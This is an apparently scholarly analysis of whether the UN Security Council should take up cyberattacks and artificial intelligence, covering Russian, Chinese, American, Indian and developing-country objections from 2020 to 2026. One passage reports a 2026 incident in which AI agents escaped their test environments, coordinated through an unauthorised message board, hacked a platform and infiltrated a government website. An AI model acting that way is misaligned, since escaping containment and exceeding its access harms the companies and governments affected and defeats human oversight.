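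In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the climate convention itself. China and Russia have resisted a larger Council role partly on the grounds that climate change belongs under the convention, whereas the United States now rejects both forums. Sponsors of a Council resolution therefore risk losing the United States if they reaffirm the convention to satisfy China, but omitting it would confirm the suspicion that they want to replace it. The American departure also weakens the argument that the convention brings all the responsible states together, but it does not strengthen the case for moving the subject to the Council, where the United States would still have a veto.

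## Cyberattacks: the argument that a working forum already exists

A cyberattack that shuts down another country's power grid or hospitals is hard to call a development issue, so governments that wanted to keep cyberattacks out of the Security Council could make little use of the Charter articles that assign economic and social work to the General Assembly and ECOSOC. Russia argued instead that the Assembly already had a working group on cybersecurity, open to every state, and that the Council would duplicate or pre-empt its work. This argument depends less on the Charter than on how well the working group functions.

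### Two decades of talks in the Assembly

Russia began the UN's work on cyberattacks in 1998, when it proposed the first General Assembly resolution on what Russian diplomats call international information security. The Assembly's committee on disarmament and security has dealt with the subject ever since, as Article 11 of the Charter allows.

From 2004 the Assembly relied on small groups of governmental experts. Four of the six groups reached agreement, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. They concluded that international law, including the Charter, applies to what states do with computers, and they drew up eleven voluntary norms. According to Security Council Report's *Cybersecurity* (2024), states should not, under these norms, knowingly support unlawful attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, and should respond when a state under attack asks for help.

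Russia then pushed for a forum that every state could join, and in 2018 the Assembly created an open-ended working group. Pytlak (2021), in *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 1*, calls its creation acrimonious and recalls that many people thought it could not produce a substantive consensus report. The group adopted one in March 2021. Russian ambassador Vassily Nebenzia later reminded the Council that some of its members had voted against setting up the forums they now praised.

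A second working group met from 2021 to 2025 under Singapore's chairmanship. In May 2024, on Russia's initiative, it launched a directory of officials whom governments can contact about computer attacks. Its members disagreed about what should follow it in 2025. Russia wanted a permanent working group that could take decisions, and a binding treaty. France and many other states wanted a "programme of action" to help governments carry out the existing voluntary norms. On 11 July 2025 the group adopted its final report by consensus and agreed to set up a permanent body (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*).

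| Assembly forum | Who could take part | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Six expert groups, 2004–2021 | A limited number of governments | Eleven voluntary norms; agreement that international law applies |
| First working group, 2019–2021 | All UN members | A consensus report endorsing that framework |
| Second working group, 2021–2025 | All UN members | The contact directory; agreement on a permanent body |
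| Global Mechanism, from 2026 | All UN members | An agenda for 2026 and 2027; two thematic groups |

### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The permanent body's official name combines language from both camps. The first half, about developments in information and communications technologies (ICTs) and international security, echoes the title of Russia's 1998 resolution. The second half, about "advancing responsible State behaviour", echoes the title of the programme of action.

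The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, each with two two-year phases and a review conference, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). It meets for two weeks a year. One week is for a plenary and the other is for two thematic groups, one on particular security challenges and one on helping states build their defences. Only the plenary takes decisions, by consensus, so any of the UN's 193 members can block one. The Mechanism can agree on norms and on practical measures such as the directory, but it cannot order a state to do anything or impose sanctions.

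The Global Mechanism started slowly. Its organisational session in March 2026 ended without agreement on the agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups, after Iran and Russia asked for changes to the agenda, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The first full plenary, from 20 to 24 July, settled both questions. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that the plenary's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, credited good faith and compromise for the outcome.

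States then spent the week discussing threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for poorer countries. The old disagreement soon returned, with Russia and several other states wanting new rules to be binding and most Western states, led by the United States, wanting them to be voluntary, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*. The thematic groups are expected to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Global Mechanism on ICTs for International Security* (2026). Since only the plenary can take decisions, the Mechanism is unlikely to adopt any new rule before 2027.

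Nebenzia told the Council in 2024 that the subject belonged in specialized forums with the relevant expertise. Yet Russia has done more than any other government to keep outside experts out of the Mechanism, the forum it recommends. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to join the Mechanism's work in 2026, and that Russia alone objected to 43. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. Many of the excluded groups run or defend computer networks. Russia was not the only state to use the rule, since European governments also rejected some Russian organisations, according to Kommersant.

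### What the Council did meanwhile

Council members have discussed cyber threats in Arria-formula meetings since 2016. Russia's reasons for objecting changed as the Assembly's work advanced. When Estonia, then an elected member, held such a meeting in May 2020, Russia stayed away. The Permanent Mission of Russia to the UN (2020) said it did so because Estonia, Britain and the United States had recently broken the custom that all members attend these meetings, and because the event undermined the UN's inclusive negotiations. At another informal meeting that August, the Permanent Mission of Russia to the UN asked the Council not to prejudge the report the working group was preparing.

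Estonia held the Council's first formal debate on cybersecurity on 29 June 2021. It had made the subject a priority in its campaign for a Council seat and wanted to explore the Council's role, according to Security Council Report (2021). All fifteen members made statements, and another 44 states sent theirs in writing. The statements are in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 1 July 2021 from the President of the Security Council* (2021).

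South Korea held the second debate on 20 June 2024 under the general item "Maintenance of international peace and security". The Council adopted the agenda without a vote. South Korea's foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul, presided. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9662nd meeting* (2024), he proposed that the Council request regular reports on cyber threats, consider those threats in its work on sanctions, terrorism and particular regions, and eventually hold meetings on attacks that break international law and harm peace. He said this should complement the Assembly's work.

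Neither debate ended in a resolution or a presidential statement. Cho read out a statement on behalf of 63 states, including Cambodia, Gambia, Guyana, Liberia and Morocco as well as Western governments, but it is not a Council text. *Joint Statement on the Use of Information and Communications Technology* (Permanent Mission of Italy to the UN, 2024) reproduces it. Portugal asked for a presidential statement reaffirming the eleven norms, and Switzerland said it would support a Council text to that effect.

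The Council does mention cyber threats in texts on other subjects. The United Arab Emirates cited resolution 2341 of 2017, on protecting critical infrastructure from terrorists. The Council has similarly mentioned climate change in its resolutions on Lake Chad and Somalia.

### Who agreed with Russia

In 2021 Nebenzia called the Assembly the key forum and said Russia would oppose any attempt to use the Council to revise agreements reached there. In the UN's English translation, he accuses the Council itself of trying to impose "unilateral interpretations" of those agreements. In the Russian mission's English version, *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia*, he blames "some stakeholders" for trying to impose such interpretations on the Council. The mission's version makes better sense, because the Council had adopted nothing on the subject.

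By 2024 he was arguing that the Council had no need to take part. He warned that spreading the topic over several forums could undo decades of work, and that moving it to the Council would exclude every non-member from the decisions. He said the Council's task was to respond promptly to real threats, not to hold "a philosophical exchange of views".

China gave this argument only indirect support. Its ambassadors, Zhang Jun in 2021 and Fu Cong in 2024, wanted all states to take part equally in making rules within the UN, and Fu wanted those rules to be binding. Neither said the Council should leave the subject alone. They were more concerned about the military use of computer networks. Zhang urged caution in applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace because China feared this would make cyber warfare seem legitimate.

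India did not make the encroachment objection. Its foreign secretary, Harsh Vardhan Shringla, called Estonia's debate timely and said states could no longer ignore threats from cyberspace. He spoke mainly about terrorists and governments that use computers to support them. In 2024, when India was no longer on the Council, its delegate again welcomed the debate and wanted attacks on critical infrastructure treated as acts of terrorism. Less than six months after Shringla's speech, India voted against the climate resolution, partly because it would move decisions away from a body open to all. The Assembly's cyber working group was also open to all, so India's choice of forum seems to have depended on the subject.

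Western members wanted a larger role for the Council but differed on what that role should be. The British minister Lord Ahmad said in 2021 that the Council should respond to cyberattacks "just as it would to threats posed by conventional means". In the same speech he confirmed that Britain was developing its own cyber operations for military purposes, which partly explains Russian and Chinese suspicion. The United States wanted the Council to consider cybersecurity in every part of its work. France asked for regular expert briefings, and Japan wanted the Council to monitor serious incidents.

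In 2024 Switzerland proposed the clearest division of labour, under which the Assembly and its expert bodies would write rules of behaviour while the Council would study the risks and deal with specific cases. Several states that preferred the Assembly accepted much the same division. Brazil's ambassador called the Assembly the right forum but said the Council could respond to concrete incidents that threaten peace, according to the afternoon record of the UN Security Council's *9662nd meeting* (2024). Munir Akram of Pakistan, who had signed the G77's 2007 protest letter on climate change, acknowledged the Council's "important role" in dealing with specific cyber threats. Egypt encouraged the Council to consider technology in its work on peacekeeping and terrorism, but opposed using it "as a legislative body".

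Egypt had grounds for its fear. Mozambique, an elected member, wanted the Council to set norms for both states and companies. Guatemala suggested a system of sanctions to regulate behaviour in cyberspace. Either proposal would have let the Council's fifteen members settle questions that all 193 UN member states were negotiating. Russia's argument about exclusion is persuasive against both.

The argument that a working forum already exists is much less persuasive against a Council debate. Singapore, which chaired the working group and had the most reason to resent a competing forum, told the Council to avoid duplication. But it was open to more debates and said it could not rule out a Council role, since a cyber incident might lead to conflict. El Salvador suggested a separate Council agenda item on digital threats, and two years later its ambassador became chair of the Global Mechanism. Neither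 government seems to have thought that a Council debate endangered the Assembly's work.

### How much duplication matters

Nebenzia was right that the 2024 debate repeated earlier discussions. As he pointed out, every state that spoke belonged to the working group, which was already discussing similar questions. Many speakers endorsed norms they had endorsed in the Assembly. But a day of repetition does the Assembly very little harm, and the working group agreed on its permanent successor thirteen months later.

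He had a better argument in 2021, when he complained that Western states were choosing the parts of a balanced package that suited them. The consensus reports said that existing international law applies to cyberspace, which Western governments stress, and that states might also need new norms, which Russia stresses. A Council text that repeated only the first point would favour one side. The concern was reasonable, because Switzerland's list of principles for the Council to reaffirm included existing law and the eleven norms but did not mention new ones. However, a presidential statement needs Russia's consent, so Russia could have insisted on including both points, though states outside the Council could not have.

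Russia's objections were each defensible when it made them, but together they also leave no point at which the Council could properly discuss cyberattacks. In 2020 Russia wanted the Council to wait for the working group's report. In 2021, once the report was finished, Russia warned the Council not to reinterpret it. In 2024 it objected that a new working group was already dealing with the subject. The permanent Mechanism makes this problem worse because it will always have work in progress. Russia has used the same reasoning about AI.

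Russia's argument has little legal support in the Charter. Article 12 restricts only the Assembly, and no article requires the Council to wait while an Assembly body works. The argument is therefore mostly about good practice, and its strength depends on whether the Assembly's forum can do what the Council would otherwise do.

### When a particular state is under attack

The Assembly's forum is clearly better for writing norms, because every state takes part and governments are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. But progress is slow. Egypt, which supports the forum, told the Council in 2024 that states' implementation of the voluntary norms was "quite minimal at best".

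The Assembly's forum is badly suited to responding to a particular attack. Costa Rica told the Council that it was still feeling the effects of ransomware attacks two years after they hit its health system, social security and finances. Albania said that hacker groups linked to Iran had tried to destroy its government's systems in 2022. The working group could discuss such events as examples, and the contact directory could help officials reach each other. But the group works by consensus, so it cannot condemn an attack if the accused government objects, and it meets too rarely to manage a crisis. The full Assembly could adopt a recommendation by vote, but only the Council can order sanctions.

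Nebenzia describes the Council's mandate as responding promptly to real threats. By that description, the Council should consider a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity during a conflict.

Georgia's case suggests that raising a cyberattack in the Council may achieve little. In October 2019 a large cyberattack hit Georgian government and media websites. Estonia, Britain and the United States raised it in a closed Council meeting on 5 March 2020, under "any other business". Afterwards the three told journalists that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied it and said there was no evidence. Russia would have vetoed any Council resolution blaming it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain on decisions about its peaceful settlement, but the Council has seldom applied that rule, and Russia would have denied being a party. The Council can therefore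 fill the gap left by the Assembly's forum only when the accused state has neither a veto nor an ally with one.

### Proof of who did it

Identifying who carried out an attack is the most serious difficulty for a Council response. In 2024 Nebenzia said that victims often learn of an attack late and through circumstantial evidence, and that tracing its source is even harder. He argued that until states solved this problem and agreed on a common approach, Council discussions could become exchanges of "unsubstantiated allegations" that deepen international divisions.

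Supporters of a Council role largely accept that cyberattacks are hard to attribute. The European Union's delegate said that governments' use of hired criminals was making attribution even harder. A wrong finding by the Council would also do far more damage than a wrong accusation by one government, because it could oblige every state to impose sanctions, and the accused could not challenge it in any court. States with large intelligence services would supply most of the evidence, and smaller states could seldom check it.

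Permanent members also face much less risk of a finding against them. Iran's ambassador told the Council that his country was a victim of Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged its nuclear facilities. Press reports have attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and the United States could veto any resolution that held it responsible. Iran and other states without vetoes therefore have more reason than Russia to worry about unproven accusations.

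The difficulty of proving who was responsible can also be a reason for the Council to act. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned members in 2021 that uncertainty about responsibility could lead to unintended armed responses. Two governments close to retaliating may need an outside body to examine the evidence, and an investigation can start without agreement on who is guilty. Germany pointed out in 2024 that Article 34 of the Charter already lets the Council investigate a situation that might cause friction, and the Philippines suggested that the Council study specific incidents.

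Russia's condition, by contrast, could postpone Council action indefinitely. Nebenzia said the treaty Russia proposed in 2023 would regulate how states attribute attacks, but Western governments reject it. If the Council must wait for an agreed method of attribution, either camp can block action by refusing to agree.

The Council's Panel of Experts on North Korea, which monitored sanctions, examined such evidence. It was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies from 2017 to 2023, worth about $3 billion. Nebenzia complained that the panel had approached Russia about computer attacks on a tip from one state, and could supply no further data when Russia asked. If so, the panel's evidence in that case was poor. But on 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended a month later. Russia said that the panel was no longer doing its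 job and that the sanctions no longer reflected reality. Other members linked the veto to Russia's alleged purchases of North Korean arms.

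## Objections raised in the Council's AI meetings, 2023 to 2026

Russia repeated much of its case against a Council role in cybersecurity when the Council took up artificial intelligence (AI), but several other governments changed their positions. China had wanted no follow-up to the 2007 climate debate, yet in 2025 it called the Council's role on AI indispensable. Pakistan, which signed the Group of 77 (G77) protest letter in 2007, thanked South Korea for holding an AI debate. The United States, which had brought AIDS, human rights and then AI to the Council, became the most outspoken opponent of international rules on AI.

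| Meeting | Convened by | Who objected, and to what |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023, briefing | United Kingdom | Russia: a general link between AI and threats to peace, duplication of other forums, supranational oversight |
| 19 December 2024, ministerial briefing | United States | Russia: rules led by the West. China: governance by a few countries |
| 24 September 2025, open debate | South Korea | Russia: the fit with the Council's mandate, and too many Western members. United States: global governance of AI |
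| 23 September 2026, ministerial briefing | France | Russia: harm to specialized forums, and too few developing countries. United States: any drift towards global governance. China: monopoly and exclusive blocs |
| 24 November 2026, open debate | Latvia | India: export controls, and rules made without developing countries |

Britain, the United States, South Korea and Latvia all used the general agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security" and so avoided a dispute over a separate item on AI. Members also held Arria-formula meetings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one in December 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Switzerland held another in May 2024, and Greece, France and South Korea held a third in April 2025.

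### Russia's case in 2023

The record of the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, the *9381st meeting* (2023), shows no objection to the agenda. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the Council to exercise leadership on AI, but he also welcomed proposals for a new UN body outside the Council. That body, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model, would help to set up and run agreed systems of monitoring and governance.

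Russia opposed that proposal and doubted the premise of the meeting. Polyanskiy said in *Statement by Chargé d'Affaires of the Russian Federation Dmitry Polyanskiy* that the choice of the Council for this discussion "was not obvious to us". He argued that AI was at an early stage and too much about it was unknown. He said that even the British concept note for the meeting gave no concrete argument for a natural link between AI and international peace, at least not yet, and he called attempts to establish a general link "somewhat far-fetched".

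Polyanskiy had put the question to an AI system, and he read its answer to the Council. According to the answer, AI could pose "a certain threat to international peace and security" through cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, but could also do good. He concluded that AI agreed with him. The answer supports him only in that a government can accept those three dangers and still deny that AI in general threatens peace. But accepting them would be a reason for the Council to discuss them, which Polyanskiy also opposed.

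He wanted to leave autonomous weapons and cyberattacks to specialized forums. A group of governmental experts in Geneva, under the treaty on inhumane weapons, was already working on autonomous weapons, and the General Assembly's working group covered cyberattacks. He thought duplicating their efforts would be counterproductive. He said experts first had to establish what the risks were, how large they were and what might be done about them, and that this could take more than a year.

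His remaining objection was about sovereignty. Russia opposed supranational bodies to oversee AI and considered it inadmissible for any state to apply its own AI rules outside its territory. This objection counts as much against a new agency that the Assembly might create, which is what Guterres had in mind, as against the Council.

### From a premature subject to an unrepresentative Council

At the second formal meeting, in December 2024, Russia warned against imposing Western-led rules and norms, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*. The warning was clearly aimed at the United States, whose secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired the meeting and told members that his country had been working to set rules for the use of AI and to mobilise a collective response. Yann LeCun of Meta, one of the invited experts, gave Russia's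 earlier argument some support when he said there was no evidence that current forms of AI posed an existential risk.

Polyanskiy raised the legal objection again in September 2025. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine transcript of the debate, he said Russia found it difficult to see how such a generic topic fit the Council's mandate under the Charter. He added that the Council has only fifteen members, far too many of them Western. TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* reports that he also considered it too early to bring the subject to the Council.

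The rest of his speech makes this hard to accept. He warned that AI could affect the stability of the whole system of international relations, that nobody fully understood its risks, and that a race between rival powers could endanger humanity's future as the arms race had. If these risks are real, it is hard to see why the subject was not yet timely. He also spoke about AI's contribution to the world economy and its effect on jobs, subjects that belong to the Assembly and ECOSOC under the division of labour Russia was defending.

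His choice of forums also had a practical weakness. He again recommended the Assembly's cyber working group, but it had adopted its final report two months earlier, and its permanent successor had not yet met.

On the eve of the debate, Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described Russia and other members, which it did not name, as wary of treating AI narrowly as a security issue. They preferred broader discussions in the Assembly and specialized forums. Still, nobody objected when South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, opened the meeting. Russia needed six other members to stop the debate and would have lost a vote. China and at least six developing countries on the Council went on to welcome the debate.

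By September 2026 Russia had made unequal representation on the Council its leading objection. According to RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states predominate in the Council and want to consolidate their lead in AI. He therefore saw a high risk that they would impose a self-interested approach on everyone else and undermine the prerogatives of inclusive specialized forums. He also said that Africa, Asia and Latin America had so few seats that the Council would hardly hear developing countries.

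The distribution of seats gives him only modest support. In 2026 Western states held six of the fifteen: France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark, Greece and Latvia. Africa, Asia and Latin America held eight, including China's, which is a little over half, while the G77 and China claim to represent two thirds of the world's nations. The imbalance is much greater among the vetoes, since Western states hold three of the five.

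Six Western members could not impose anything on Russia either, because Russia can block a presidential statement or a resolution alone. The danger Repkin described is real for a developing country that has neither a veto nor a seat, but not for Russia, whose veto is part of the inequality he complained about.

Repkin also accused Western states of holding closed summits on the responsible military use of AI, without most developing countries. The accusation has some merit, but South Korea and the Netherlands, which hosted the first two summits, also took the subject to the General Assembly, which adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024. They also held regional consultations in Islamabad in June 2025 with Pakistan and Spain.

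Repkin's best evidence was the work of the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, which had adopted a report by consensus at the start of September 2026. The report contains a working definition of such weapons, shared views on how international law applies to them, and criteria for human control. Repkin considered it unwise to undermine this work, and an objector can fairly cite it to show that a specialized forum produces results. But states had set up the group in 2016, so the definition took about ten years, and Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026.

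Repkin recommended taking cyberattacks carried out with AI to the Global Mechanism, the Assembly's new permanent forum on cybersecurity. In RAPSI's account, he named no forum for AI systems that escape human control, the main subject of the meeting. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports that he wanted each state to decide on the controls for itself. He accepted a multilateral dialogue on AI, including its consequences for international peace, as long as it was intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus.

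Neither account reports him repeating that the link to peace was far-fetched or the subject premature. Russia had shifted from asking whether AI was a security matter to asking who should handle it.

### The security link after the incidents of 2026

Events had made the earlier position harder to defend. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) takes this account from the Assembly's scientific panel on AI. On the day of the Council meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*).

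The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Council alongside Yoshua Bengio, the scientific panel's co-chair. Bengio told members that they faced a threat that none could contain alone and that "does not respect the borders we defend". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole.

France drew a more specific legal link between AI and the Council's mandate than Britain had in 2023, arguing that AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The Council has dealt with the spread of biological and chemical weapons for decades, so a government that accepts resolution 1540 will find it awkward to argue that this concern falls outside the Council's mandate.

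A European diplomat, speaking anonymously before the meeting, cited a different danger. The diplomat said that a loss of control over AI fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" because algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. This argument fits the cautious reading of the Charter, under which the Council looks at new causes of violence.

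Britain's foreign secretary used a much looser argument than France did, and it gives governments that fear encroachment more reason to worry. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he says that the Council "was founded to address the greatest collective challenges of our time". Article 24 gives the Council a narrower responsibility, for peace and security. Poverty is also a great collective challenge, but the Charter assigns it to the General Assembly and ECOSOC.

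The incidents prove less than the speeches suggested. One company's agents hacked another company and got into a friendly government's website, and neither event came close to causing armed conflict. If the agents had entered a rival power's military networks, however, that government might not have believed it was an accident. The incidents easily meet the low threshold of "friction" in Article 34, which is enough for a discussion, but they fall far short of showing a threat to the peace under Article 39.

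### The American objection to any global rules

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States in 2025 and 2026. At the 2025 meeting, he said his country totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" in governing AI, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He included worries about "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress, and he saw the right path as lying partly in the independence and sovereignty of nations.

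In September 2026 he went further. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) quotes him as saying that international dialogue, in the Council and elsewhere, "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He said the American people's representatives would legislate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. The day before, President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology.

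Kratsios based his objection almost entirely on sovereignty, not on the Council's competence. He did not argue that AI belonged to the General Assembly, and he would have objected just as strongly to rules made there. He wanted "this body and others like it" to share best practices that help states build their own capacity. That is an odd task for the Security Council, since comparing national regulations is much closer to the work of ECOSOC and the specialized agencies.

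The US objection also reflects the politics of one administration. Under President Joe Biden, the United States made AI a main event of its December 2024 Council presidency, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken called on states to condemn malicious uses of AI. Nine months later, with the Charter unchanged, a new administration rejected international control of AI in the same chamber.

Kratsios's word "drift" expresses the old fear that a debate leads to a statement and then to binding rules. The United States has less reason for this fear than almost any other country, because it can veto anything the Council might adopt, and the General Assembly can only recommend. A more plausible worry is that shared international standards would influence the laws of other countries where American companies sell their systems. But those laws would be sovereign decisions by other governments, which is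 what Kratsios recommended.

The Australian case shows a difficulty with regulating AI country by country. Australia can pass its own AI laws, but the agent that infiltrated its website came from an American company. If each government regulates only at home, the states that host the leading laboratories decide how much risk other countries face. Sierra Leone's foreign minister had made a related complaint in the 2025 debate, saying that a few countries and companies held immense power over the rest of the world.

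Sovereignty could also be an argument for common rules. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that AI affects the sovereignty of states, and he suggested the UN convention on cybercrime as a legal basis for protecting their data. The same day, Bengio warned governments not to cede national sovereignty to companies or their models. The Pacific island states had earlier used the sovereignty argument in the same way over climate change.

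The United States did accept that AI incidents can be a matter between governments. Before Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, on 24 September 2026, the two countries discussed a system for notifying each other of incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal. Such a deal fits Kratsios's position because both sides consent to it, but it leaves out the other 191 UN members, who may also need to know about such incidents.

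Russia and the United States agreed that states should control AI through national law. But Russia wanted all governments to negotiate in the UN's specialized bodies, while the United States wanted no negotiations on global rules.

### China and India

In its reported speeches, China has never asked the Council to stay out of AI. In 2023 it said that AI should not become a "runaway horse". In December 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI, according to China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024). This objection about representation seems to apply equally to the Council, which has only fifteen members, but Fu was criticizing technological barriers based on ideology and did not direct the argument at the Council.

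Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, went further in 2025 when he called the Council's role in advancing global AI governance "indispensable". The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), stresses the urgent need for a consensus on governing AI. But Ma gave the Council limited tasks. He wanted it to explore uses of AI in peacekeeping and to pay attention to misuse by terrorists and criminal networks. He looked to the UN as a whole for general rules, with norms based on broad consensus, and he welcomed the scientific panel and annual dialogue on AI that the Assembly had just created.

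China's position is close to the division of labour that Switzerland proposed for cybersecurity, with the Assembly writing rules and the Council dealing with security. It is also easy for China to hold, because China can veto any Council text that threatens its industry, and supporting UN-centred governance aligns it with developing countries, while the United States remains apart. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework.

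Ma warned governments against "overstretching the concept of national security", by which he meant trade barriers and the severing of supply chains. A government that wanted to keep AI off the Council's agenda could make a similar argument about international security.

In September 2026 Fu condemned certain major powers for seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly, as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. He rejected exclusive groups of friendly countries in the technology sector, warning that they would lead to incompatible technical standards, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. Russia made a similar complaint about Western clubs that day, but concluded that the Council should not take up AI, while China concluded that more cooperation was needed, including better systems for regulation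 and emergency response.

India was not on the Council for any of the AI meetings, so it could speak only when the format allowed. At the 2025 open debate, its delegate, Sibi George, recalled Prime Minister Narendra Modi's call for AI governance and standards that uphold shared values, address risks and build trust (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).

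At the Latvian debate in November 2026, the Indian ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, asked that the use of new technology in conflicts "respect sovereignty" and follow international law, according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). Like Russia, he wanted to deal with autonomous weapons under the Geneva treaty. He did not say that the Council should therefore stay out of the subject, and he called terrorists' misuse of AI a matter of grave concern.

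His complaint about unequal treatment concerned technology more than seats. According to ETV Bharat's Telugu report, he criticised export controls and licensing that deny technology to others, and a tendency to treat the Global South as consumers with no part in deciding how to develop, regulate and use AI. The last point is about representation, but he directed it at rule-makers in any forum. India has therefore treated AI as it treated cybersecurity, and quite differently from climate change.

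### Developing countries that wanted the Council to act

In the 2025 AI debate, several developing countries on the Council asked it to do more, whereas most objections to the 2007 climate debate had come from developing countries.

| Speaker in 2025 | What the government wanted from the Council |
|---|---|
| Somalia | Guidelines for the use of AI in peacekeeping and security operations, regular monitoring of threats, and ways to hold those who misuse AI responsible |
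| Guyana | Action to ensure the responsible use of AI, and the use of AI to detect breaches of sanctions and ceasefires |
| Panama | International standards, and independent auditing of AI systems |
| Sierra Leone | Good practice in peace operations, and safeguards for human control in military uses, as a complement to the Assembly's work |

Panama's foreign minister said that the Council "was not created to passively observe the changes of the world". Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said he deeply appreciated South Korea's initiative and found it especially significant that its president was presiding. Mozambique had said in 2024 that the Council had a crucial role in making AI a force for peace.

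Several things help explain Pakistan's change of tone since the 2007 letter. It had a seat on the Council in 2025 but not in 2007. AI is also much more closely tied to weapons than emissions are, and Asif used the debate to make a thinly disguised accusation that India had used autonomous munitions against a nuclear-armed neighbour. He kept to the G77's broader argument. He wanted any governance of AI to have the legitimacy of the UN system, and he asked that developing countries have the capacity, access and voice to shape it.

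For developing countries as a group, the main difference from climate change was probably that they had less to protect. They had feared that the Council would weaken the climate convention's division of duties, but no AI treaty gave them anything comparable. The General Assembly had created its AI panel and dialogue less than a month before the debate, and neither could bind companies or states. On AI, these governments feared exclusion from both the technology and the rules, and a Council debate at least let them complain about it to the countries concerned.

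Some governments asked the Council to do far more than the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) considers proper. Panama wanted it to promote general standards for a civilian industry, which is close to the norm-setting the movement's leaders condemned in 2024. Poland's president suggested that the Council take the lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce limits on its use against people. Greece's prime minister wanted the Council to "rise to govern the age of AI". Similar proposals about climate change would have met strong protests.

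The Security Council Report preview of the 2025 debate mentions no letter from the G77 or the NAM, but it was published the day before, so it would not have covered any complaints delegates made in the chamber. Agreeing on a joint protest would have been awkward because several members of both groups were asking the Council to act. Even if the groups did not object over AI, that would not amount to consent, because the NAM's 2024 summit document still opposed moving any subject from the Assembly to the Council.

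Developing countries repeated the representation claim in 2026 but still did not direct it at the Council. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a Council member, said that developing countries could not be merely users of technology designed elsewhere or recipients of norms they had not adequately helped to shape. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* quotes her alongside similar remarks by the prime minister of Belize. Both wanted a part in governments' rule-making. If the Council ever made such rules, the same objection would apply to it.

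### What the Council has produced

Published accounts of the five meetings mention no resolution or presidential statement on AI. The nearest text is S/PRST/2024/6, an October 2024 presidential statement on science and international peace and security. Switzerland held the presidency that month, and its foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, chaired a briefing on anticipating the effects of scientific developments. Fu (2024), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, told the briefing that the new technological revolution brought fresh challenges as well as benefits.

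All fifteen members, including Russia, had to agree to the statement on scientific developments. This weakens Russia's argument the following year that AI was too generic a topic for the Council's mandate, since science is even more generic. Russia can answer that following scientific developments commits the Council to very little, whereas a text on AI would invite members to choose among competing rules. This distinction is reasonable, but it concerns what the Council does with a subject, not whether the subject is within its mandate.

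Members that wanted a text on AI had to issue their own. On 31 December 2025, its last day on the Council, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international peace with France, Denmark and Greece, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The statement is not binding and represents four of the fifteen members, all of them European. South Korea, which had convened the September debate, did not join it, nor did any of the developing countries that had asked for action at that debate.

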